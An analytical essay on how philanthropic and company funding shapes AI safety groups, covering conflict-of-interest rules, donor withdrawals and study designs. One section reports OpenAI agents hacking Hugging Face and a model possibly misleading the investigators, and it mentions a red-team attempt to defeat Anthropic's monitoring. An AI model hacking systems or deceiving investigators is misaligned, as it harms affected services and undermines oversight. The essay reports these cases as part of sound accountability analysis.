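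The accusation later became part of a fight between AI companies and their investors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Dario Amodei published a statement defending the company's record and its cooperation with the administration. By then a political committee backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had announced more than $100 million to support candidates who opposed strict AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, according to Transformer, and its employees gave $401,250 to campaigns supporting four politicians who favor regulation.

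Rich people were therefore paying to influence AI policy in both directions. This makes it harder to credit one network with the outcome, but it doesn't address the original complaint that a few donors had more say than everyone else.

### Evidence from drug trials

Medical researchers have studied sponsors' influence far more carefully, because they can compare thousands of drug trials that ask similar questions, some funded by industry and some not. Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined the results of 75 papers that made this comparison in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review for Cochrane, an organization that summarizes medical evidence. They report risk ratios, which divide how often something happens in industry-sponsored studies by how often it happens in other studies.

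| Outcome | Risk ratio | If it happened in 50 of 100 other studies |
|---|---|---|
| Results favor the sponsor's product | 1.27 | 64 of 100 sponsored studies |
| Conclusions favor the sponsor's product | 1.34 | 67 of 100 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 42 of 100 |

The last column uses 50 only as an example, and the real rates vary. The evidence on harmful side effects was too imprecise to show a difference in either direction.

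The sponsored studies did not have worse methods by the usual standards, and they were somewhat more likely to keep patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. The difference must therefore come from something standard quality checks miss. A company can compare its drug with a weak alternative, choose a dose that makes a competitor look bad, or leave disappointing results unpublished. Companies may also test the drugs they have most reason to think will work, in which case part of the difference comes from their choice of drugs rather than from bias.

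In AI safety, too, a sponsor can affect the outcome through the choice of question, without anyone falsifying data, so a careful review of a group's methods would not prove its independence. Authors can also interpret the same result more or less favorably, so we should compare a report's findings with what its summary emphasizes.

The size of the effect in drug research does not apply to AI safety research. A drug company sells the product it tests, whereas Coefficient does not sell AI models, and researchers have no agreed way to label an AI safety paper "favorable". The closest parallel would be a developer that pays for an evaluation of its own model, or a shareholder in that developer who funds the group performing the evaluation.

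### Evidence from the civil rights movement

Donors can also change a group's goals. In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), the political scientist Megan Ming Francis used archives to study how white donors affected the NAACP, the leading American civil rights organization. In the 1910s and 1920s, the NAACP put much of its effort into stopping lynching and mob violence. The Garland Fund, a foundation that supported radical causes, had other priorities and promised money for a legal campaign in which education became central. Francis argues that the NAACP, which badly needed the money, moved its agenda toward the donors' priorities, a process she calls "movement capture".

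The campaign eventually led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools. But Black Americans continued to face racial violence while the group's attention moved elsewhere. Donors can therefore redirect an organization toward something of great value even when the people it represents would have chosen differently.

The donors and recipients in this case were not entirely separate, because James Weldon Johnson, who led the NAACP in the 1920s, sat on the Garland Fund's board. The NAACP's own lawyers also had reasons to think that courts offered a better chance than Congress, which had failed to pass a law against lynching. Historians have to judge how much of the change the NAACP would have made without the money.

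Francis's evidence is stronger than a complaint from a rejected applicant because she could compare the organization's priorities before and after the donor became involved, and read the letters the two sides exchanged at the time. Nobody has published a similar collection of letters between AI safety donors and their grantees. Her work suggests that if these donors have this kind of influence, it should appear less in altered findings than in projects that groups planned and then dropped.

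### Groups that oppose their donors

Some funded groups have acted against their donors' financial interests. Good Ventures gave the Center for AI Safety $9.2 million in the year to June 2023. In 2024 the center's advocacy arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions. Meta, the source of Moskovitz's fortune, opposed the bill. Tallinn has long supported the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. Anthropic is a leading competitor in that race.

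These groups opposed their donors' investments, but they may still have shared their donors' opinions. Tallinn wants speed limits and off-switches, so he may be paying the institute to say what he believes. A group that contradicts its donor's views would be a better test of independence.

Epoch AI has published views that differ from those of its funder Coefficient, formerly Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's researchers had published detailed models of how AI could speed up its own development and then transform the economy. In 2025, two Epoch researchers argued in its newsletter that most of AI's economic value would come from automating ordinary work across the economy, and that automating research mattered less than many people thought. Coefficient, which supplied more than 90% of the gifts that Epoch itemizes, continued to support Epoch and promised it $68 million more in 2026.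 Transformer also printed Elmore's accusation against Coefficient, and disclosed in the same article that Coefficient was Transformer's main funder.

Such examples show that donors don't always get agreement, but they can't show how often groups hold back, because criticisms that groups decide not to publish can't be counted. Muehlhauser posted a list of staff and grantees who had criticized AI companies, which a colleague had compiled from convenient examples. A reader soon pointed out that it included writers at Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox that Open Philanthropy had never funded, and he withdrew them. Even a perfect list would have to be compared with groups that had other donors to show whether the funding affected what groups said.

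### How a study could tell selection from pressure

Researchers could follow funded and rejected applicants from a few years before they applied to a few years after. They would collect everything the groups published and ask readers who did not know the funding history to mark each item that criticized a donor or a company in which the donor had an interest. Selection would appear as a difference between the two sets of groups before any money arrived, and pressure as a change afterward. The numbers in the table are invented.

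| | Critical items before | Critical items after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded groups | 10% | 6% | −4 points |
| Rejected groups | 30% | 32% | +2 points |

The 20-point gap in the first column can't be an effect of the grant, because nobody had received it yet. The estimated effect of the grant is the change among funded groups minus the change among rejected ones:

(6 − 10) − (32 − 30) = −6 points

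Someone who looked only at the later figures would see a gap of 26 points and might blame all of it on the donor.

This method assumes that both sets of groups would have changed by the same amount without the grants. That is more believable if we compare groups that barely received a grant with groups that narrowly missed one. SFF would be a good place to try this, because its evaluators give every serious applicant a numerical value, and its 2026 round had about 200 proposals and 115 grants. The applications that evaluators recommended but SFC did not help with had passed the same test of quality, but SFC may have refused them because of what the groups say, so using them as the comparison could reintroduce selection bias.

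The same round could also help distinguish pressure from selection, because its application page had not mentioned Moskovitz. Groups that did not expect his money could not have applied because of it. If they became less critical of Meta or Coefficient after learning that he was funding them, and groups that had received only Tallinn's money did not, pressure would be a more likely explanation than selection.

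Researchers could use grant renewal dates to test whether groups anticipate a donor's wishes. If an organization criticized Coefficient less in the six months before each decision on its next grant, then returned to its usual level, that would suggest caution about losing funding, since its basic opinions are unlikely to change on that schedule. Researchers would have to check that the staff weren't too busy with the application to publish anything.

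A survey could find some of the criticism that nobody published. Staff might not admit to censoring themselves, so researchers could use a method that hides each person's answer. Half the staff, chosen at random, would see four harmless statements and report only how many were true of them. The other half would see the same four plus a fifth: "I have dropped or softened a piece of work because of how a funder might react." If the first half reported an average of 2.1 true statements and the second half 2.4, about 30% of the staff had probably dropped or softened work for this reason.

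All these methods study organizations that exist and have applied for money. A group that shaped its whole plan around a donor before first applying would seem to have always agreed with that donor. Groups that were never founded because the likely donors seemed hostile would not appear at all. To find these cases, researchers would have to interview people who are still deciding what to start. For example, they could ask applicants to Project Tailwind what they would build if Coefficient had not published a list.

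## Which funding rules protect groups that assess AI companies?

After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outsiders study what the agents had done. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they published a 91-page analysis on August 26, the same day OpenAI published its own 37-page account. OpenAI did not pay them, but it still had influence over their work that no donation rule could have removed.

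### Who paid for the investigation

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that METR does not take payment from companies for assessments like theirs. Greenblatt worked as a contractor for METR. The organization says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

Redwood relies on Coefficient Giving, which helped it get started and gave it $36.6 million in November 2025. In 2026 Coefficient's staff recommended more than $70 million for the next two years. Coefficient mentioned Greenblatt's part in the investigation when it announced this larger grant, so Redwood did not lose its donor's support by examining a frontier developer.

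But the developer was OpenAI, and Moskovitz had invested in its competitor Anthropic. When Smith told Alexander Berger that some people see Coefficient as the "Anthropic Foundation", Berger rejected the description. We have no sign that Coefficient influenced the investigation, but a donor with ties to one developer could welcome bad news about another, so funding can bias a group against a company as well as in favor of one.

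OpenAI gave the investigators free credits for its models, and they used roughly $400,000 worth to analyze the data. Their time was worth far less. Even if all three had worked on nothing else for the four weeks before publication, their combined pay at the midpoint of METR's advertised range would have been about $91,000. METR could have afforded to buy the credits, since $400,000 is 0.6% of the commitments it had just raised.

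### What OpenAI controlled

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used. Nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice, for six days in total, and supplied more data when they found gaps.

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, according to Redwood Research. They also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either. To read so much material in so little time, they relied on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

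The two sides agreed on seven questions before the work began. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added the seventh. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behavior arose in training, or whether the company's planned fixes were adequate. Readers therefore won't learn whether OpenAI was careless, however honest the investigators were.

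OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

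In a footnote, the investigators acknowledge that METR depends on good relationships with companies. They worried that a bad experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and this affected their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their findings. They deserve credit for admitting this, but it is almost exactly the kind of pressure that funding rules are supposed to prevent. METR can replace a donor who leaves, but it can't replace access to OpenAI, which only the company can grant.

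A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation* blamed OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has also asked for more access, so that outside experts can run the models involved and analyze their training data.

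### Refusing money linked to AI companies

METR was once open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies if the donors were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. In March 2026 it told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions". It added that it was usually stricter in practice and had turned down donations to protect its impartiality. METR's *Why donate?* now excludes all gifts made "by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies.

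The words "at the direction of" extend the rule to grants that employees recommend from donor-advised funds. A ban on employees' own gifts would still allow those grants.

If none of the $71 million came from company employees, the old rule would have let them give almost $71 million more before their gifts reached half of the total. That is the most the change could have cost METR. The actual loss is probably smaller, though nobody knows how many employees would have given. METR competes with the same companies for staff, and the money it is turning down could have helped it match their salaries.

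The rule still leaves some ways for AI wealth to reach METR:

- A former employee who kept company shares is no longer an employee.
- An employee can give to a pooled fund that later chooses to support METR, without directing the money there.
- An investor may own far more of a company than most of its staff do. METR accepts donations that SFF recommends, and Tallinn, who finances SFF, led Anthropic's 2021 funding round.

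The Astralis Foundation, one of METR's donors, applies a similar rule to its own pooled fund. According to Manifund, it refuses money from major AI companies, their employees, governments, and political parties active in AI policy. METR, by contrast, receives money from the UK's AI Security Institute and has a contract with the European AI Office. A government that pays for assessments may want evidence for a law it already favors, or may not want to upset a company it hopes will invest in the country. But a public body must also answer to voters, so its money could balance that of private donors.

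Astralis refuses company-linked money but has still grown quickly, with about $100 million planned for 2026, so such a rule evidently does not prevent a fund from raising large sums. Astralis also has more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant. Its refusal rule did not create that variety, and a fund with the same rule could still get all its income from one donor.

Dependence on one donor is a more serious question for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer. Tarbell refuses corporate contributions from companies directly involved in developing and deploying frontier AI. It also "currently" refuses personal gifts from their employees, a qualifier that makes the second promise easier to drop. Neither promise restricts funding from Coefficient, Transformer's main funder.

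Transformer promises in its *Editorial standards and ethics* that funders play no part in choosing or reviewing its stories and that it will disclose when it reports on them. Under those rules, a donor to Transformer has less say over an article than OpenAI had over the Hugging Face report, even though OpenAI paid METR nothing.

Disclosure also requires somebody to remember every relationship. When Transformer published its article about Anthropic employees' giving, it disclosed its own link to Coefficient but not that Longview, which the article also discussed, had donated to Tarbell. It added that disclosure later.

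### Taking companies' money and disclosing it

Epoch AI accepts paid work from the companies it studies. It has tested models for Google DeepMind and xAI and run a small pilot for Anthropic. For OpenAI, it developed FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for AI models. Epoch AI publishes a list of such projects, though it may leave out those worth less than $30,000.

Before accepting a project, Epoch asks whether it will have full editorial control over anything it publishes and whether the results will be public. It aims to charge at least as much as commercial consultants so that its donors don't subsidize its clients. These conditions protect Epoch from a company that wants to change a report, but less from one that might hire someone else next time.

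Epoch's list lets readers find conflicts of interest they would otherwise miss. For example, it shows that OpenAI paid for the development of a test that Epoch has since used to evaluate a Google DeepMind system, so readers can ask whether that gave OpenAI an advantage. But the list gives no prices, so readers can't tell a $40,000 contract from a $4 million one.

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their users, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be "fairly compensated for their work" and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. One such industry is financial auditing, where companies pay the accountants who check their books.

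Burden-sharing is a reason to make AI companies pay for outside tests. When METR assesses OpenAI's models without charge, METR's donors cover a cost that OpenAI could easily pay. But if a company that pays also chooses its tester, testers have a reason to please it. Apollo therefore combines payment with rules on conflicts of interest.

Contracts can also restrict what a tester may say. In *We are committed to transparency*, the research group FAR.AI says it may sign confidentiality agreements and is often unable to comment on tests of unreleased models. It promises never to sign anything that would jeopardize its freedom to comment on publicly available models. This protects public debate after a release, but FAR.AI may still be unable to give a warning beforehand that might stop the release.

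### Capping one donor's share

GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, limits how much of its own budget can come from one source. Coefficient and Good Ventures together may cover at most 20% of its operating expenses, according to GiveWell (2017). Counting the two together makes sense because each could otherwise cover 20% with money from the same couple.

If a capped donor gives D and everyone else gives O, a 20% cap requires

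D ≤ 0.2 × (D + O), which means D ≤ O/4

Under a 20% cap, a group has to find four dollars elsewhere for every dollar the capped donor gives. An organization with thousands of donors can manage this, but it would devastate most AI safety groups. Epoch's listed gifts include $47.85 million from Coefficient and $2.21 million from everyone else. With the cap, Coefficient could have given only about $550,000, and Epoch would have lost $47.3 million, or 94% of the total. Redwood would need $140 million a year from other donors to accept $35 million a year from Coefficient. In 2025, all the other funders in Manifund's table gave only $157 million to the whole field.

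A gentler cap might be more useful. A group could limit its main donor to 80% of its funding and lower the limit by ten percentage points each year, which would give it time to find other donors. The limit would have to apply to the ultimate donor, or Moskovitz could give the maximum through Coefficient and then give more through SFF.

Even GiveWell's strict cap covers only its operating costs, such as salaries and rent. Reid announced that Coefficient and Good Ventures will commit $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations from 2026 through 2028. If they withdrew, GiveWell could still pay most of its staff but would have far less money to direct. Tuna also sits on GiveWell's board, and GiveWell's chief executive sits on Coefficient's. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, a forum post about an earlier commitment, argues that the two organizations are not independent of each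 other, though its author discloses a conflict of interest in some of its recommendations.

### Giving the shares away

Coefficient has tried to remove a conflict of interest on the donor's side. On October 22, 2026, it announced that it would by default give the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for bed nets, any shares it receives from investing in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. The stated aim is to keep Coefficient's AI policy work "credibly independent", according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Manifund says Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

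Suppose Coefficient invests $10 million in a company that sells tests for AI models, and also funds a group campaigning for a law requiring such tests. If the law passes and the company's value triples, Coefficient would gain $20 million from a law it helped promote. Under the new policy, the malaria charity owns the shares and gets the gain. Neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures profits directly, so critics have less reason to think they support the law for the money.

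But Coefficient already gives the charity a great deal. In August, it contributed $212 million of Good Ventures' money to a single bed-net grant (Coefficient Giving, 2026). If the donated shares later produced $30 million, Coefficient could reduce its next malaria grant by that amount and spend the savings elsewhere, almost as if it had kept the shares. We have no evidence that it plans to do this, and the foundation expects to wait some time before the shares produce any cash. Coefficient could make the separation more convincing by choosing a charity it doesn't otherwise support, or by promising not to count the shares when it decides on grants.

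The policy also covers only Coefficient's future investments, and the words "by default" allow exceptions. It does not apply to the donors' personal wealth, so Moskovitz could still gain from decisions that raise the value of any AI investments he has kept. It also does not apply to grantees' own holdings, such as Epoch's AI and semiconductor stocks.

A funder can also have a conflict of interest when someone else owns the shares, because a funder that chose to back a company and praised it publicly will want it to succeed. If Coefficient also funds the group that assesses the company, the group may know which result its donor would prefer.

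### What Anthropic asks of its reviewers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets the company's own rules for managing the risks of its models. According to Transformer, the February 2026 version recommends that major developers commission independent bodies to review their safety claims and requires that these reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic.

Karnofsky said that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to such reviewers. This possibility raises a difficulty, especially since he described many of them as "socially integrated into the AI safety community".

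If "financial interest" covers only shares, loans and contracts, a nonprofit that relies on those donations has no financial interest in Anthropic, but it could still lose money by criticizing the company. For example, a reviewer might have a budget of $10 million a year, including $4 million from Anthropic employees who give a fixed percentage of their wealth, all of it in Anthropic shares. A damaging review that lowered the share price by 10% would cost the reviewer $400,000 a year. If the review also persuaded half of those donors to stop giving, the loss would be $2.2 million a year, or 22% of the budget. A reviewer who owned $4 million of Anthropic stock and got no donations from its staff would lose only $400,000, once. A rule that forbids the shares but allows the donations would therefore block only the smaller conflict of interest.

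Anthropic's share match makes it even harder to separate company money from employees' gifts, because when the company matches a gift three to one, it supplies three quarters of the total. A nonprofit that refuses corporate money but accepts employees' gifts would have to decide whether to return the company's portion.

METR avoids the problem by refusing both. It has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models, and in early 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the company's internal monitoring and security systems. Three other potential reviewers, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had no published policies on gifts from frontier developers' employees as of March 2026, according to Transformer.

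### What each rule blocks and costs

The next table compares the rules. The last column shows only the money that a group or donor gives up. It leaves out the losses from a conflict that damages trust, which could be larger in the long run.

| Rule | Conflict it blocks | Conflict it misses | Cost in lost money |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR takes no payment for assessments | Wanting to be hired again | Need for access and free credits | Fees that companies would have paid |
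| METR refuses frontier developers' employees' gifts | Fear of upsetting donors who work for the company | Investors, former staff and pooled funds | Up to about $71 million in six months, compared with its old rule |
| Astralis refuses money from AI companies, their staff and governments | Company and government influence over a grantmaker | Investors who don't work for a company | Unknown, but it still plans to give $100 million in 2026 |
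| Tarbell refuses money from frontier developers and their staff | Fear of upsetting companies it covers | Reliance on philanthropic funders | Unknown |
| Epoch lists its paid work | Hidden relationships | The incentive to please a client | Little or none |
| GiveWell caps one donor at 20% of operating costs | Needing one donor to pay the staff | Reliance on the donor to follow its recommendations | $47.3 million if Epoch had applied it to its listed gifts |
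| Coefficient donates its shares | Direct profit from laws it promotes | Donors' other AI investments, and savings on malaria grants | The shares' future value |
| Anthropic bars reviewers with a financial interest | Reviewers who own its shares | Possibly donations from its employees | Small, unless it covers those donations |

METR and Epoch could each adopt the other's best rule. METR would lose very little by publishing how much each donor gives, unless some donors insist on privacy. Epoch might lose much more by refusing company contracts, though outsiders can't estimate how much without knowing its fees.

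None of these rules would have given the Hugging Face investigators more access or stopped OpenAI from redacting their report. Groups that study only published models and public data can largely avoid such restrictions, but groups that investigate incidents inside a company can't.

### When the law requires an audit

A legal duty to admit auditors could weaken companies' control over access. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Illinois passed a law in July 2026, SB 315, that will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits from 2028 and publish summaries. The audits will check whether companies are meeting their obligations. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which supported the bill, argues that auditors need deep and secure access to non-public information. MINT Research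 also describes a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts, so it could not have prepared its model for them.

Under such a law, companies could no longer refuse all audits, so METR would have less reason to worry that a harsh report might discourage them from admitting outsiders. But companies could still avoid a particular auditor. Since they commission the audits, they can presumably choose a firm with a reputation for leniency.

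The law also makes free assessments harder to defend. Anthropic takes in enough revenue in less than an hour and a half to pay for a $10 million audit. If METR did the same audit for free, philanthropists would be paying for a company to meet its legal duty. If METR declined, the work would go to groups that accept fees.

Companies could instead pay into a common fund, and someone else could choose the auditors. The *AI Safety Fund* of the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, came close to this for research grants while a separate organization ran it, but the Forum later took over. A fund for audits would need a manager the companies could not replace and income they could not withdraw. A compulsory levy of 0.05% on Anthropic's current annual revenue of about $68 billion would raise about $34 million a year, roughly what Redwood will receive annually from Coefficient.

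## What happens when a main donor leaves, and would more donors help?

A group that turns down or loses a large donor has to find the money elsewhere or do less. The collapse of the FTX Future Fund in 2022 and Good Ventures' decision in 2024 to stop funding certain fields show how AI safety groups have coped with such losses. They are also a rough test of whose contribution the work was, because work that ends when a donor leaves probably depended on that donor.

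### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, supplied most of the Future Fund's money. The fund started in February 2022 and planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year on improving humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety. By June it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute (2023). Fortune (2022) reported that it had awarded $160 million in grants by September.

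FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11. The fund's staff resigned and warned, in a letter that Fortune quoted, that they probably could not honor many of their commitments. Bloomberg News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire* put the unpaid promises at about $90 million. That is about 56% of the $160 million the fund had awarded by September, though the share would be smaller if the fund awarded more grants after that.

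Groups that had already received their money could lose it too, because a bankrupt company's estate can try to recover gifts the company made before it failed. Effective Ventures, a pair of charities that housed several effective altruism projects, paid the estate $26.8 million, the same amount it had received from FTX in 2022. Its *EV updates* explains that any part of the payment that didn't come from FTX money came from donations whose original donors supported this use. The estate did not pursue everyone. According to a court document discussed in *Habryka's Quick takes*, suing many of the smaller groups that had received FTX money secondhand would have cost more than it was worth.

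The Alignment Research Center (ARC) decided to return its $1.25 million grant from FTX because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022) says that the center had spent little of the grant and that other supporters were happy to fill the gap, so losing the money probably ended little or no work there.

The case also makes it harder to say who the ultimate donor was. Prosecutors later accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers, and a jury convicted him of fraud. If the grants came out of that money, the customers were the ultimate donors, without having agreed to it. They may not have borne the cost in the end, since most were likely to get back about 118% of what they had held, according to Fortune's *FTX customers will get their money back and more* (2024).

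After the Future Fund collapsed, other donors replaced only part of the funding the field lost. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, invited grantees who had lost funding to apply for help. It gave $753,162 to support individuals' career transitions and made separate grants to organizations. Berger (2024) wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that his staff had expected the Future Fund to eventually give away tens of billions of dollars. Its collapse cut their forecast of all funding for global catastrophic risks by more than half.

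Open Philanthropy assumed by default that halving a field's funding doubles the good that one more dollar does. On that assumption, the collapse was a reason to give much more, as the simple giving model also predicts. In early 2023, Open Philanthropy lifted a pause on new commitments in this area and started hiring. But by the end of that year, its grants for catastrophic risks had not grown much, and it had raised its standard for making them.

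This is weak evidence against the model, because groups that needed to replace FTX's funding were asking Open Philanthropy, which had also lost money. Its available assets fell by about half in 2022, partly because Meta's share price dropped, and had recovered only half of the loss by March 2024.

### Good Ventures' withdrawal

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave several fields that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. Open Philanthropy had given away more than $750 million in 2023, mostly from Good Ventures, so those fields probably received less than $40 million a year in total. Good Ventures said that the decision was its own, not Open Philanthropy's, and that it hoped other donors would take over some of the work.

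The discussion under the forum post *An update from Good Ventures* identified some of these fields: the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, digital minds (whether AI systems could matter morally), and groups connected with the rationality community, an online movement focused on clear thinking and AI risk. Moskovitz explained there that each field also took up his attention, energy and political influence, and that money was not the constraint. He also felt responsible for grantees he couldn't know personally. He preferred to stop funding the rationality community even if the funding seemed likely to do good on balance.

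Replacement funding was uneven. The Navigation Fund, a foundation set up by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, agreed to support the research group Rethink Priorities' work on insect welfare through 2026, but the group's other work on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. SFF had planned to give $5 million to $15 million in a 2024 round and gave more than $19 million. One evaluator in that round estimated that groups cut off from Good Ventures had to meet a standard 1.5 to 3 times as high as other groups did.

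Lightcone Infrastructure suffered from both withdrawals. It runs LessWrong, the rationality community's main forum, and Lighthaven, a conference venue. Its three largest funders had been the Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and SFF. Its fundraising appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, describes what happened to each:

- The Future Fund disappeared, and Lightcone paid FTX's estate $1.7 million, about half of what it had received. Legal fees consumed another 15%.
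- Good Ventures stopped accepting recommendations to fund Lightcone.
- Tallinn and Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs SFF's grant process, advanced the money for the settlement. In return, Tallinn planned to pay only half of SFF's future recommendations until the withheld half reached $1.29 million.

If each funder had supplied a third of the money, only half of SFF's share was left, which is one sixth of the total. Lightcone's annual budget fell from $8 million to $3 million in 2023. Much of that drop came before Good Ventures' announcement, but Open Philanthropy had already started to leave. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* (2023) records $2.96 million over two years, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for Lightcone's work outside LessWrong.

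McCaleb and another cryptocurrency entrepreneur, Vitalik Buterin, each gave $1 million in 2023, and smaller donors also contributed. Lightcone also took in about $1.8 million from its venue, Lighthaven, in 2024 and expected $2.6 million in 2025, enough to cover the venue's running costs and interest.

The largest donor's withdrawal also set back an effort to find other donors. Lightspeed Grants was meant to help donors other than Tallinn give money away, but Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, said he stopped much of this work because Open Philanthropy had cut its funding for everything except LessWrong. Moskovitz replied that he also wanted more funders, and accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time.

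Lightcone's losses support the hidden-contributor hypothesis more strongly than ARC's do. According to Habryka, who has an interest in the matter, most of Open Philanthropy's AI staff still thought LessWrong was well worth funding. If so, the organization was as good as before but could do much less without its main donors. Its staff still contributed something the donors had not paid for, by finding new supporters and making the venue cover its costs.

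Good Ventures later reversed part of its withdrawal. In October 2025 it became willing to consider grants for digital minds again. In 2026 Moskovitz helped fund Lightcone Commons, Habryka's new platform for donors, though the money goes to projects the platform's evaluators recommend, not to Lightcone itself.

### A market with one buyer

Lewars, the donor adviser, would rather have two organizations the size of Coefficient than one twice as big. He compares the present situation to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer. Suppose a company employs all 10 researchers in a field for $200,000 each and has to offer everyone $210,000 to attract an eleventh. Hiring that researcher adds $310,000 to its costs, because it pays the new salary of $210,000 and a $10,000 raise to each of the other 10. If two companies employed five researchers each, the one that hired the eleventh would see its own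 costs rise by only $260,000. A single buyer therefore tends to hire fewer people and pay them less.

The comparison is imperfect because a donor who wants the research done has no profit to protect by buying less of it, and because AI companies compete for the same researchers. But those companies don't compete to fund independent groups that want to criticize them. Coefficient can come close to being the only buyer of those groups' work, so work it doesn't want may never happen, which is a bigger risk than underpayment.

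Lewars also thinks one organization can't be good at every size of grant, because a $100 million grant and a $100,000 grant need different levels of scrutiny and speed. He doubts that a large funder can more than double its giving in a year. Coefficient's expected growth is close to that limit. It directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, and Berger expected about $2 billion in 2026.

For Lewars, the real test of concentration is whether another funder could become a group's main supporter if the current one left. To replace Coefficient across the whole field in 2025, the other funders in Manifund's table would have had to give 3.6 times as much as they did. Based on the forecasts for 2026, they would have to give about 2.2 times as much, which is still unlikely at short notice but more plausible than in 2025.

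### How much more can a new donor's dollar do?

In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving estimates that it can typically find grants for outside donors that are two to five times as cost-effective as the AI safety grants Good Ventures would make with a little more money. Coefficient was recruiting donors, so it had an incentive to be optimistic, but it was also conceding that Good Ventures, its largest partner, was leaving better opportunities unfunded.

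Some of those opportunities are groups that Good Ventures chooses not to support. Others need a different kind of donor. A European policy group may have more influence with European funding, and a conservative group with conservative funding. Other donors can also fund opportunities that Coefficient has missed. Coefficient acknowledged that it had been slow to expand its technical safety grants and said it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been making such grants.

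New donors can also let groups accept more of the money that Good Ventures already wants to give. Many of Coefficient's top grantees don't want most of their funding to come from a single source. If a group accepts at most half of its funding from Good Ventures, each dollar from another donor lets it accept one more dollar from Good Ventures.

We shouldn't count that second dollar as a pure gain, because Good Ventures would otherwise have spent it elsewhere. Suppose a dollar does v times as much good at this group as at Good Ventures' marginal grantee. The outside dollar adds v. The matching dollar also adds v, but the marginal grantee loses 1, so the total is

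v + (v − 1) = 2v − 1

The outside dollar is worth 2 if v is 1.5, and 5 if v is 3. So Coefficient's range is plausible even if the best outside opportunities are only 1.5 to 3 times as good as Good Ventures' marginal grants. If Good Ventures won't fund a group at all, there is no match and the multiplier is v.

Coefficient also argued that AI safety as a whole had too little money, and estimated that philanthropists spent about 20 times as much on climate change. But that is a reason for anyone to give more, including Good Ventures, so it doesn't explain why an outsider's dollar would do more good.

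Outside donors' advantage has probably shrunk since 2025. Manifund expects Coefficient's AI giving to grow 2.4-fold in 2026 and everyone else's to grow 5.4-fold. If the two pools funded separate groups, and a dollar's value fell in proportion to the money already there, the advantage would fall by a factor of 5.4 ÷ 2.4, or about 2.2. Coefficient's estimate of two to five would become roughly 0.9 to 2.3. The pools overlap, so the real change should be smaller, but the old estimate may not apply to new donors in 2027.

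### How more funders can do more harm

With more donors, several may each investigate the same applicant, and two may unknowingly pay for the same work. Applicants also have to deal with more funders. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, describes pooled funds as a way to spare applicants from assembling a budget from many small gifts.

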